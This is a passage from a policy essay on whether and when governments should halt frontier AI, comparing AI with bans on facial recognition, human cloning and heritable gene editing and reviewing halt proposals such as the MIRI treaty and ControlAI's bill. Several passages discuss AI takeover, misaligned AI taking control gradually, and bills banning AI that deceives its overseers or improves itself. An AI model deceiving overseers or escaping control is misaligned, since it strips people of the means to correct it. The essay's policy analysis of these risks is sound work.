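No such estimate exists for dependence, but it grows with use. A hospital that has reorganized around AI will object to any rule that threatens its next upgrade, and investors in new data centers are counting on further progress. AI companies also have more to spend on politics as they grow. Barnett mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. He grants that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI. By late 2026, about two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, so growing use doesn't automatically bring public support.

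Nobody knows where the points of no return are. It is unclear how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, but the actions he lists stop well short of a halt. Governments could require new chips to report their location, sell small buyers access to a data center instead of chips, and make companies disclose what their models can do. They could also begin sharing information with rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

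These steps are cheap, and they would preserve most of what governments would need to impose a halt later. But tracking chips doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict the research itself, which is already a large part of a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor open model releases, but they also want governments to stay ready to change course. The case for early action conflicts with their support for open releases, because governments can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

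The shrinking time left to impose a halt matters a great deal for biological weapons, where one leaked model could be enough to enable an attack, but it matters less for jobs. A bank that has replaced its staff with AI can't hide that, and the government can tax or regulate the bank even if chips are widespread.

### Halting now, slowing down or preparing

Scher and colleagues want to halt now because nobody can tell where the point of no return is, and they accept that the halt might last for decades. Their case would be stronger with evidence that waiting can't work, for example because harms become permanent before anyone can measure them, or because algorithms are improving so fast that chip controls would soon be useless. Without such evidence, a halt gives up the benefits of better AI to prevent harms that might have been corrected later.

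Plan A, the decade-long slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, would have the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both countries could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on capability, stopping for several years once AI matched the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan doesn't wait longer because treaties tend to collapse, training gets cheaper, and a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade.

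A slowdown also lets computing power build up. If a deal to slow down collapsed, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would therefore let each country disable or destroy data centers that its rival had built since the deal. America might build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 percent.

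Plan A would still leave little time to deal with slow harms. Under the plan, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by 2036–37, and people would live on a generous dividend. With the economy doubling every year, a law that took three years to pass would take effect in an economy eight times as large as when it was drafted. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, accepted in the discussion under *AI 2040* that a longer halt might be better. A slowdown makes most sense if inspections work, rivals will cooperate and institutions would use the extra time well. The last condition matters most to someone worried about lost influence, but it has the least evidence to support it.

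A smaller slowdown could begin in one country. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests letting American companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI can speed up research a great deal, this rule slows progress when it is fastest. Even people who doubt that progress will accelerate might accept it, because companies would lose little by following it if AI can't speed up research much.

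The third policy is to prepare for a halt and wait. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies asked for something close to this in July. They wanted Washington to help develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI. IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, responded in August with 23 preparatory measures. Its plan would give the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year and build a data center whose work outsiders could verify. Companies would shift resources away from the most dangerous kinds of automated research only after crossing a threshold set in advance. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty that would likewise restrict development only if models came close to causing global threats.

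IFP also wants more electricity and more American data centers, partly to protect the country's lead. Building them might give the government more leverage, but it would also speed up the technology the government is preparing to restrain.

Preparing to halt AI later is the best choice if the means of halting will last for some years and governments can agree on a trigger. Harm is a poor trigger because it takes so long to notice. A trigger based on what models can do would come sooner, but it would sometimes stop AI that was never going to hurt anyone. Such false alarms are acceptable when the danger is a pandemic virus, but probably not when it is job losses, since governments can compensate people who lose their wages.

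### What the progress of 2026 changes

The events of 2026 are consistent with AI's abilities advancing quickly and its effects arriving more slowly. IFP's August report cited evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. In November, the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Yet American payroll data through June showed no widespread job losses, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

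Their argument is weakest where AI speeds up AI research. Most of the obstacles they describe arise outside the laboratory, because hospitals, law firms and factories have to change how they work. A company that automates its own research avoids many of these obstacles, although it still needs chips and time to run experiments. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. It also found mixed evidence of any acceleration so far. Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend, but as of August, tests by the research group Epoch AI did not. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would begin in 2027.

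If that forecast is even roughly right, a legislature that takes three years to pass a law has to start before it sees the harm. This makes the case for preparing now very strong, even for someone who expects AI to change most workplaces slowly. It also favors a limit like the nine-month rule, which matters most if the forecast is correct. The case for an immediate halt also depends on the claim that no trigger would come in time. The best test of that claim would be independent measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders can't make without access to the companies' records.

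## What bans on facial recognition, human cloning and heritable gene editing show

Governments have often banned technologies without fearing a catastrophe. More than twenty American cities and counties forbid their police to use facial recognition, and dozens of countries forbid human cloning or heritable gene editing. Supporters of these bans cited racial bias, surveillance, dignity and consent, which are similar to the reasons for halting AI that don't depend on a sudden takeover. The bans offer some evidence on whether legislators will pass a halt for such reasons, and whether they will keep it once somebody badly wants the technology.

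### San Francisco and the cities that followed

A facial recognition system turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and searches a database for the closest matches. Police mostly use it to identify people in photos or videos. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its own departments to use it. The ban is one clause of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which lets departments use other surveillance tools, such as license plate readers, if the supervisors approve a policy for each one. The ordinance provides no such route to approval for facial recognition, and it also forbids departments to use information that somebody else obtained from it.

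The supervisors stated in the ordinance that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's freedom from "continuous government monitoring", and that these dangers substantially outweighed its benefits. Studies at the time had found that the software was worse at identifying Black people. Engineers can work on that problem, so technical progress could weaken the first objection. But it strengthens the objection to monitoring, because a system that never made a mistake would be ideal for following everybody.

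Other cities soon copied the ban, including Berkeley within months. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) notes that San Francisco had modeled its wider surveillance law on one of Berkeley's own laws. Roughly 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, the year of the protests over George Floyd's murder, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

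Portland, Oregon, went furthest, banning facial recognition in September 2020 both by city agencies and by private businesses open to the public, such as shops and hotels. The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* lets people unlock their own phones with their faces, and lets businesses use the technology where another law requires it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater, so enforcement doesn't depend on the city noticing violations. The code mentions privacy and higher error rates for women and people of color. It describes the ban as a safeguard until the city has better policies, but gives no date or test for ending it.

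Industry objected more to Portland's ban than to the earlier ones. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, while a local business group asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The city passed the ban anyway. Amazon spent a trivial sum for a company of its size, which suggests that it had little at stake in one mid-sized city.

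### How police got around the bans

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition had exemptions from the start. It doesn't cover the federally regulated parts of the airport and port, and the district attorney and the sheriff can exempt an investigation by certifying in writing that they need the technology. In December 2019 the Board of Supervisors had to amend the ban because ordinary phones and tablets come with facial recognition built in. City staff may now have such devices if they can't delete the feature and don't use it.

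Most problems with local bans on facial recognition have come from police using searches run by other agencies or businesses. The Markup reviewed 17 local bans and found that officials in six of the cities said police could still get results from outside. Pittsburgh's ban exempts software that other police forces produce or share, and a council member who voted for it said it "does not stop facial recognition". In Madison, Wisconsin, a police spokesman said officers could use matches provided by businesses. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, thought her officers could too, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the city's law had no such exemption.

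EFF, a digital rights group, advises cities to prevent this by also banning the use of outside results. San Francisco did so, but a department doesn't violate the city's ordinance by receiving a match it didn't ask for. In 2020 the city's police circulated a photo of a suspect in a shooting, and a regional intelligence center that runs a face search on every such request sent back a name. The police said officers had already recognized the man. City officials insisted that the ban ruled out using the match, and the department said it would not use such matches in the future.

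A later Washington Post investigation, summarized in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, found that San Francisco's police had outsourced at least five searches, none of them successful. Police in Austin, Texas, had made 13 requests to a neighboring force, some of which led to arrests. These numbers are small for cities of that size. The bans probably stopped routine searches, but nobody can be sure, because prosecutors in many places don't have to tell defendants that an algorithm identified them.

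### Repeals, and new bans in 2026

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and relaxed the ban a year later. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reports that the companies that make the software had limited input when the ban was passed, and that their lobbyists came prepared the following year. Federal tests had also found large improvements in accuracy. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) replaced the ban with a list of 14 permitted uses, including identifying suspects, victims and missing people. Police still may not track an identified person through public places in real time, and a match can't justify a warrant.

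The new law requires software that scores at least 98 percent for true positives in a federal test, with little variation by race or sex. That score measures how often a system finds the right person, and the law sets no separate limit on how often the system picks out the wrong one. If a system wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people, a search of a million faces will produce one false match on average, and a search of 1.2 billion will produce 1,200. Federal immigration agents have an app that draws on more than 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). So if databases grow faster than error rates fall, the risk to innocent people could rise even as the software improves.

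Repealing Virginia's ban seems to have changed very little. In the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), 151 of 154 police departments said they had not used the technology in 2023 or 2024. Those that had never looked into it mostly cited a lack of money or said they hadn't thought of it. Bans are easier to pass when few people want what they forbid, and if the survey is roughly right, this one hadn't been preventing much use either, though some departments may have hidden theirs.

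New Orleans had a stronger reason to repeal its ban. Homicides there over two years were 67 percent higher than in the previous two, and police asked for every possible tool. In July 2022 the city council allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations, with what the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) calls new "guardrails". A private nonprofit, Project NOLA, soon began running live facial recognition on about 200 cameras and sending alerts to police officers' phones. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) calls this a clear violation of the 2022 rules, which allowed searches only in specific cases. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 and asked the council to loosen the rules. The sponsor of a measure to do so withdrew it that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*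 (2025).

Supporters of a temporary ban have to win a second vote to keep it, and that vote may come at a bad time. California banned facial recognition in police body cameras in 2019, but state senators had added an expiry date of January 1, 2023. By then, reports of shoplifting and smash-and-grab robberies were in the news, police opposed an extension, and the ban lapsed.

Even so, most of the city bans survived. About 23 cities had passed one by the end of 2021, and the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell the technology, counted 21 cities and counties with bans in 2024. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let the police try new surveillance tools for a year before getting the supervisors' approval, but the ban on facial recognition stayed in place. States have mostly preferred limits to bans. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque,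 2025) counts 15 states with some limit on police use by the end of 2024.

Campaigners against facial recognition had a new success in Milwaukee in February 2026. More than 60 residents attended a hearing at which police leaders admitted that they were using the technology while the policy to govern it was still a draft, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). The department announced a moratorium the next day. The moratorium is voluntary, so the department could drop it just as easily. In WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026), one of the commissioners who oversee the police says that residents' opposition would have been enough for her even if the technology were "the best thing ever".

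Bans on facial recognition now mainly target businesses. In May, Syracuse's lawmakers voted unanimously to ban biometric surveillance by businesses (WRVO, *Syracuse lawmakers vote unanimously to ban use of biometric technology by businesses*, 2026). A similar bill in New York City had the backing of the mayor's administration and most of the council (Lane, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, 2026). Madison Square Garden's owner has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers who were suing it, and their complaint does not depend on the software making mistakes. The New York bill had not passed by November 13, when the campaign group S.T.O.P. was still asking the council to act.

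Cities cannot stop federal agencies from using facial recognition. Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that some local officers who help with immigration arrests can use a federal face-scanning app, and that about 1,300 police agencies take part in the program that probably covers those officers. Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026) reports that five members of Congress reintroduced a bill in September that would stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems and withhold some grants from states without a matching ban.

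### Human cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. They had put the nucleus of an udder cell, which contains nearly all the cell's DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and grown the embryo in another sheep. It took 277 such eggs to get one lamb. In principle, someone could do the same with a human cell.

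Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, asked private companies to hold off, and gave his bioethics commission 90 days to advise him. The commission agreed that trying to clone a child would be wrong at that time, mainly because of the danger to the child. Its members couldn't agree on what would be wrong with creating a healthy clone, so they recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

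In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with about 40 members at the time, adopted a protocol that prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, alive or dead. It allows no exceptions. The ban is based on dignity, on the grounds that deliberately copying somebody treats the copy as an instrument of other people's wishes. About two dozen countries have ratified the protocol.

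Safety is the easier argument against human cloning. Most cloned animal embryos die, and some of the animals that survive are sick. No child could consent to those risks. But this argument would no longer apply if cloning became as safe as ordinary conception.

Arguments about dignity and identity would remain. A cloned child might grow up expected to repeat someone else's life, perhaps a dead brother's. The usual reply is that identical twins share their genes and nobody thinks less of them. But twins start life together and no one chose their genes, whereas a clone's parents picked a particular person to copy. Philosophers still disagree about how much these differences matter. A legislator persuaded by the arguments has no reason to want a ban to expire.

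Combining these arguments made bans easier to pass, and dozens of countries passed them. Disagreement began when some governments tried to ban more. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban cloning to produce a child, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, but Britain and other countries that allowed this research refused. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The same disagreement stalled legislation in the US Congress, so the United States still has no federal law that specifically prohibits cloning a person, though several states have such laws.

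Campaigners against superintelligence could similarly fail to win the narrow ban that most of their coalition agrees on if some of them insist on also banning much weaker systems.

No one is known to have cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in December 2002 that it had, but it never produced evidence.

### Heritable gene editing

Gene editing changes the DNA in living cells. Edits to a patient's blood cells die with the patient, but edits to an embryo end up in nearly every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit them. Regulators have approved edited blood cells as a treatment for sickle cell disease since 2023, but hardly any government allows a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five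 of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos anyway, trying to make the children resistant to HIV, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing it on. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knew what else they might do. A third child from the experiment was born the following year.

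China's guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 but specified no criminal penalty. A court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally, fined him 3 million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. The authorities acted firmly, but only after He had announced his work. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public.

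In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two of the inventors of modern gene editing, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. Countries would pledge to allow no pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave notice, discussed its plans internationally for about two years, and showed that it had a good medical reason and broad support in its own society. These conditions closely resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence, which also include both scientific and public agreement. But the pledges would have been voluntary, and no global moratorium followed.

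The United States has a little-known but binding restriction on heritable gene editing. Anyone who wants to try a new treatment on patients needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2015, Congress added a clause to the agency's annual funding that forbids it to consider any application involving an embryo with a heritable change, so the FDA can't approve one. Congress did this without passing a separate law or settling the ethics, and it has renewed the clause year after year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

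The clause also keeps mitochondrial donation off limits in the United States, though its supporters may not have had that in mind. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. A woman with faulty mitochondria can have a healthy child if doctors use mitochondria from another woman's egg, but any daughters will pass on the donor's mitochondrial DNA. Britain's Parliament voted to allow the procedure in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies in July 2025.

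Investors have since become interested in embryo editing. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other groups in the field called for a ten-year moratorium, partly because editing can damage DNA in ways that are hard to detect in an embryo. The groups also had an industry to protect, since another scandal could frighten people away from treatments that affect only the patient. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and had looked for countries that might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it is researching whether embryo editing can be safe. A competitor, Manhattan Genomics, also started up in 2025.

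### Five comparisons with frontier AI

These bans are useful evidence about AI only as far as the technologies are alike.

| | Facial recognition | Human cloning | Heritable gene editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Modest for police suppliers, larger for shops and arenas | Almost none | Small for rare diseases, possibly large if parents could buy improvements | Enormous |
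| Visibility of violations | Low: a search takes seconds | Low in the laboratory, though a child is hard to hide forever | Low: an edited child looks like any other | High for the largest training runs, low for small ones and for most uses |
| Number of actors | Thousands of police forces, many more businesses | Few with the skill and the wish | Few now, but many fertility clinics could learn | A few companies at the frontier, millions of users |
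| Military use | Identifying people at borders and in war zones | None worth having | None yet | Central to American and Chinese planning |
| Clarity of the forbidden act | Clear, except for other people's searches | Very clear | Clear, except for cases such as mitochondria | Clear for a cap in FLOP, unclear for superintelligence |

The biggest difference between these technologies and frontier AI is commercial value. No large industry depended on human cloning when governments banned it. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers, and a halt would hurt share prices, construction workers and local budgets at once. Virginia's legislature gave way to the far smaller facial recognition industry within a year. But nobody sells superintelligence yet, so banning it now would take nothing away from customers, although investors who are counting on it would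 still fight the ban.

Military use also makes AI harder to ban. No army wanted clones, so governments had no reason to cheat on a cloning ban or to exempt themselves from it. Exemptions from facial recognition bans tend to go to the agencies that most want the technology. A halt on frontier AI would require the American and Chinese governments to give up something that both consider vital to their security, so arms control treaties are a better precedent for it than anything in bioethics.

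A halt on frontier AI training would be easier to enforce than a ban on human cloning or heritable gene editing, where inspectors would have to find a single dishonest embryologist. Only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and they need buildings that satellites can see. This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper, and it doesn't apply to rules on how AI is used. Those rules resemble the facial recognition bans and would probably be evaded in the same way.

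Even a clear definition can leave a gap in a ban. Britain's 1990 embryo law defined an embryo in terms of fertilization. Cloning involves no fertilization, so in November 2001 a judge ruled that the law didn't cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed a new ban in under three weeks. A cap on AI training has the same weakness, because developers may improve a model by a method that the legal definition of training doesn't cover. Legislators would need to be able to respond as fast as Parliament did, against much richer opponents than it faced.

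The five points leave out how much harm one violation does. He Jiankui broke the rules and three children live with the edits he made, but the norm survived and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. A gene-editing ban that nearly everyone obeys is a success. A halt meant to protect jobs could also succeed despite a few violations, but a single leaked model might be enough to defeat one meant to prevent biological weapons.

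### Whether moral bans outlast the safety objection

Most of these technologies have become more reliable since governments banned them, so the bans should show whether the moral objections are enough without concerns about reliability, but the evidence is mixed.

Better accuracy helped to undo some facial recognition bans. In Virginia it eased legislators' doubts, though rising crime and lobbying also mattered. Opposition revived in 2026, when the software was better than ever. Campaigners still cite wrongful arrests, of which The Washington Post had found at least seven by 2024, six of them of Black people. But in Milwaukee and at Madison Square Garden, much of the anger was about use of the technology on the public without permission, which better accuracy does not address.

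The bans on human cloning have lasted for more than two decades, but they haven't really been tested, because the safety objection still holds and very few people want a clone. Companies will clone a dog for about $50,000, but the method is far from good enough for people. In 2018, scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy monkeys.

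Expert opinion on heritable gene editing began to shift before anyone had solved the safety problem. In 2015, an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Just over a year later, the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions, after more research. Experts gave less weight to objections in principle to changing future generations once they were thinking about sick children.

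In vitro fertilization (IVF) is the most discouraging precedent for a moral ban. Before 1978, many religious leaders and some scientists condemned it as unnatural and degrading. That year Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born healthy in England to delighted parents. The Catholic Church still objects, but most countries allow IVF, and more than 10 million children have been born through it.

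Some moral bans do last despite high demand and acceptable risk. About 6,000 Americans a year donate a kidney while alive, and few are seriously harmed. Paying for a kidney has been illegal there since 1984, although thousands of people die each year waiting for a transplant. Almost every other country has the same rule. Many people feel that a market in kidneys would exploit the poor, and making surgery safer would not remove that concern.

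The difference may be that nobody could point to a victim of IVF, while it is easy to picture a desperate person selling a kidney. If scientists declared superintelligence safe, its most visible beneficiaries would be patients hoping for a cure, as with IVF. People who had lost their jobs or their say in government would also be visible, but they might find it harder to show that the technology was to blame.

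More than half of those who opposed superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette poll would also drop their opposition once the technology was confirmed safe and controllable. Supporters of a halt who care about consent, jobs or the distribution of power therefore have reason to write conditions on these into the law from the start, while they still have the votes of people worried mainly about safety.

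## Which published proposals depend on sudden takeover

Most people who have drafted proposals to halt frontier AI feared a hostile AI. Someone who supports a halt for other reasons, such as concern about jobs or concentrated power, needs to check which parts of those proposals still make sense without that threat.

Five sets of authors have published proposals detailed enough to check. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop companies from training systems more powerful than GPT-4. ControlAI has drafted a British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and published a long-term plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI treaty, and Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. Aguirre proposes four steps in *Keep the Future Human*.

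Some people who reject the idea of sudden takeover still expect misaligned AI to take control gradually, over a period of years. Others expect AI to follow instructions and worry about what people will do with it. A clause in a proposal can address one group's concern without addressing the other's.

The motives behind a proposal are a poor guide to who could support its clauses. The treaty's preamble warns that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people", and *A Narrow Path* also assumes a risk of extinction, but ControlAI's bill defines the danger as serious damage to national security. Aguirre lists concentrated power, mass disruption, new weapons and war alongside loss of control, and thinks many of these risks would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Supporters of the same bill can also disagree about the danger. According to Cappelletti, an OpenAI researcher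 backed the Sanders-Casar bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", while a Google DeepMind engineer thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome.

### Limits on training

A cap on training applies to obedient and treacherous models alike, so the fear of takeover mainly affects how low the cap is. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and adding more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model. PauseAI's proposal applies above 10²⁵ FLOP, and also to any general system likely to outperform GPT-4. Aguirre's cap would start at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit for training runs. No model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote in March 2025.

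Scher and colleagues chose a low cap on training because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and guessing too high could be disastrous. That reasoning is sound if the disaster is extinction. But they think humanity could probably survive the other risks, and if a harm is survivable, setting the cap too low is also a serious mistake, because it may sacrifice useful medicine for little extra safety. Someone who expects AI to obey could still want a cap, but would have trouble defending one this low.

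The treaty would require monitoring of every training run between 10²² FLOP and the cap. Developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. Inspectors could look for dangerous data, which suits supporters worried about biological weapons. Supporters who fear concentrated power should be alarmed that either government could block a medium-sized model anywhere in the coalition. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects such as medical technology, even above the cap, but either government could veto these exemptions too.

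The thresholds are related to the treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

and 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years. Training rarely uses chips at full speed, so the real times would be roughly twice as long. A cheat with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small training run fairly quickly, but would need years of patience for a forbidden one.

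PauseAI's proposed limit shows how badly a fixed limit can become outdated. In May 2026, its website still had the October 9, 2024 version of the proposal, though companies had since released a series of models better than GPT-4. Under that proposal today, a company couldn't train a replacement for the chatbot it already sells unless it could guarantee the new model's safety. An international agency would also have to approve training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, and a model that size can run on a phone.

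PauseAI might well reply that the companies should never have exceeded the GPT-4 limit. But someone who isn't worried about misalignment needs a separate reason to set the limit there. Job losses aren't one, since the models already on sale would go on replacing people.

### Bans on dangerous abilities

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition hardly matters in practice, because anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and nobody has to prove what the finished system could have done.

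ControlAI's bill relies much more on its definition. It covers any AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition applies regardless of the AI's goals or how quickly it acquired the ability. An obedient system would count if its owner could use it to defeat the army, which makes the bill useful against a coup. The bill also binds the Crown, so ministers couldn't build such a system. The list of protected authorities leaves out Parliament and the courts, though a leader seizing power would also want to get around them.

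The bill also restricts four "precursor skills" when an AI can use them without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Work designed to make an AI materially better at one of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life for this, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

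The clause on money is relevant to gradual disempowerment. It covers AI that can earn enough by itself to hire staff and buy services and infrastructure, which is roughly the ability a company would need to run without people. A ban on improving this ability would address the handover of the economy to AI more directly than a cap on training does, but it might also criminalize people who are only trying to automate an online shop.

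*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre describes it as sending all frontier development through a single international body, with outright prohibitions instead of graduated ones. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal. Of ControlAI's two proposals, the bill is much better for a supporter worried about concentrated power, because it doesn't create a single body whose monopoly on frontier AI would make it worth capturing.

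The Sanders-Casar bill became narrower in September. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders first defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill might have outlawed a product already on sale under that first definition, and the proposed AI agency would have had to supervise its destruction. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti reported that it covered systems that exceed human ability.

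The other half of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This again concerns a system's abilities, not its goals, although it sounds like sudden takeover. An obedient AI could meet the definition, and so could one that took ten years to reach that level.

Roll Call reports that the bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify itself. The weapons criterion doesn't depend on takeover, and it may be the first to affect companies. Anthropic believes that its Mythos 5.1 could help people make known biological weapons. Filters keep the public from using this ability but don't remove it, so a strict reading of the ban would still cover the model. Casar said he didn't want to pause all AI and was excited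 about medical breakthroughs. Whether the ban is compatible with those aims depends on how much help with weapons the new department would tolerate.

Deception is harder to define, because any chatbot that can write a spy novel can also write a convincing lie. Banning only AI that deceives its overseers would address loss of control, while banning only AI that cheats customers would address fraud. The self-modification criterion is the most closely connected to sudden takeover, because an AI that can improve itself might become much more capable before anyone reacted.

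### Clauses that assume fast progress

ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to build AI that does AI research with little human direction, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence, including a life sentence. This would outlaw a central part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, at least in Britain. The ban makes most sense if automated research would greatly speed up progress, and a life sentence is hard to defend if automation would only make research cheaper.

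PauseAI wants governments to consider limiting the publication of new training algorithms, to reduce the risk of "a sudden capability jump". A new algorithm could let small groups train models that used to require a huge data center, and then inspectors couldn't enforce the pause. That would be a problem even for someone who wanted the pause only to prevent biological weapons, so worrying about a sudden capability jump isn't quite the same as fearing a sudden takeover.

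The treaty's research limits have a similar purpose. They cover research on better training methods for general AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips and chip manufacturing. Countries would interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors inside risky organizations. Scher and colleagues worry most about unexpected advances. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a seventh. If such advances always came gradually, governments would have time to lower the cap.

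Anyone who wants the cap to last, for whatever reason, therefore needs these limits. But a supporter has to count their drawbacks among those of the halt. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and it is easier to accept when the aim is to prevent extinction rather than unemployment.

The treaty's enforcement clauses depend most heavily on sudden takeover. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks, chip seizures and finally military strikes. The treaty cites the "scale and speed" of the threat to justify acting before an attack. Members would also have to answer an accusation within five days and open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of an official demand.

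Someone who expects a slow takeover could keep these clauses but allow more time for diplomacy. Without misalignment, the treaty could keep its inspections and sanctions, but the military clause would have almost no support. Hardly anyone would try to justify bombing a data center to prevent job losses or the theft of a model. Preventing war would be a particularly poor justification, because a strike on a nuclear power could start one.

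### Aguirre's four steps

Aguirre says his measures are aimed at closing "the Gate to intelligence runaway", meaning AI that keeps improving itself beyond anyone's control. Most of the measures would be useful even if that never happened.

| Step | Main requirement | Does it need runaway self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounting | Companies report models that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation | No: regulators need these figures for almost any policy |
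| 2. Caps | No model may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Largely for the total, less for the speed limit |
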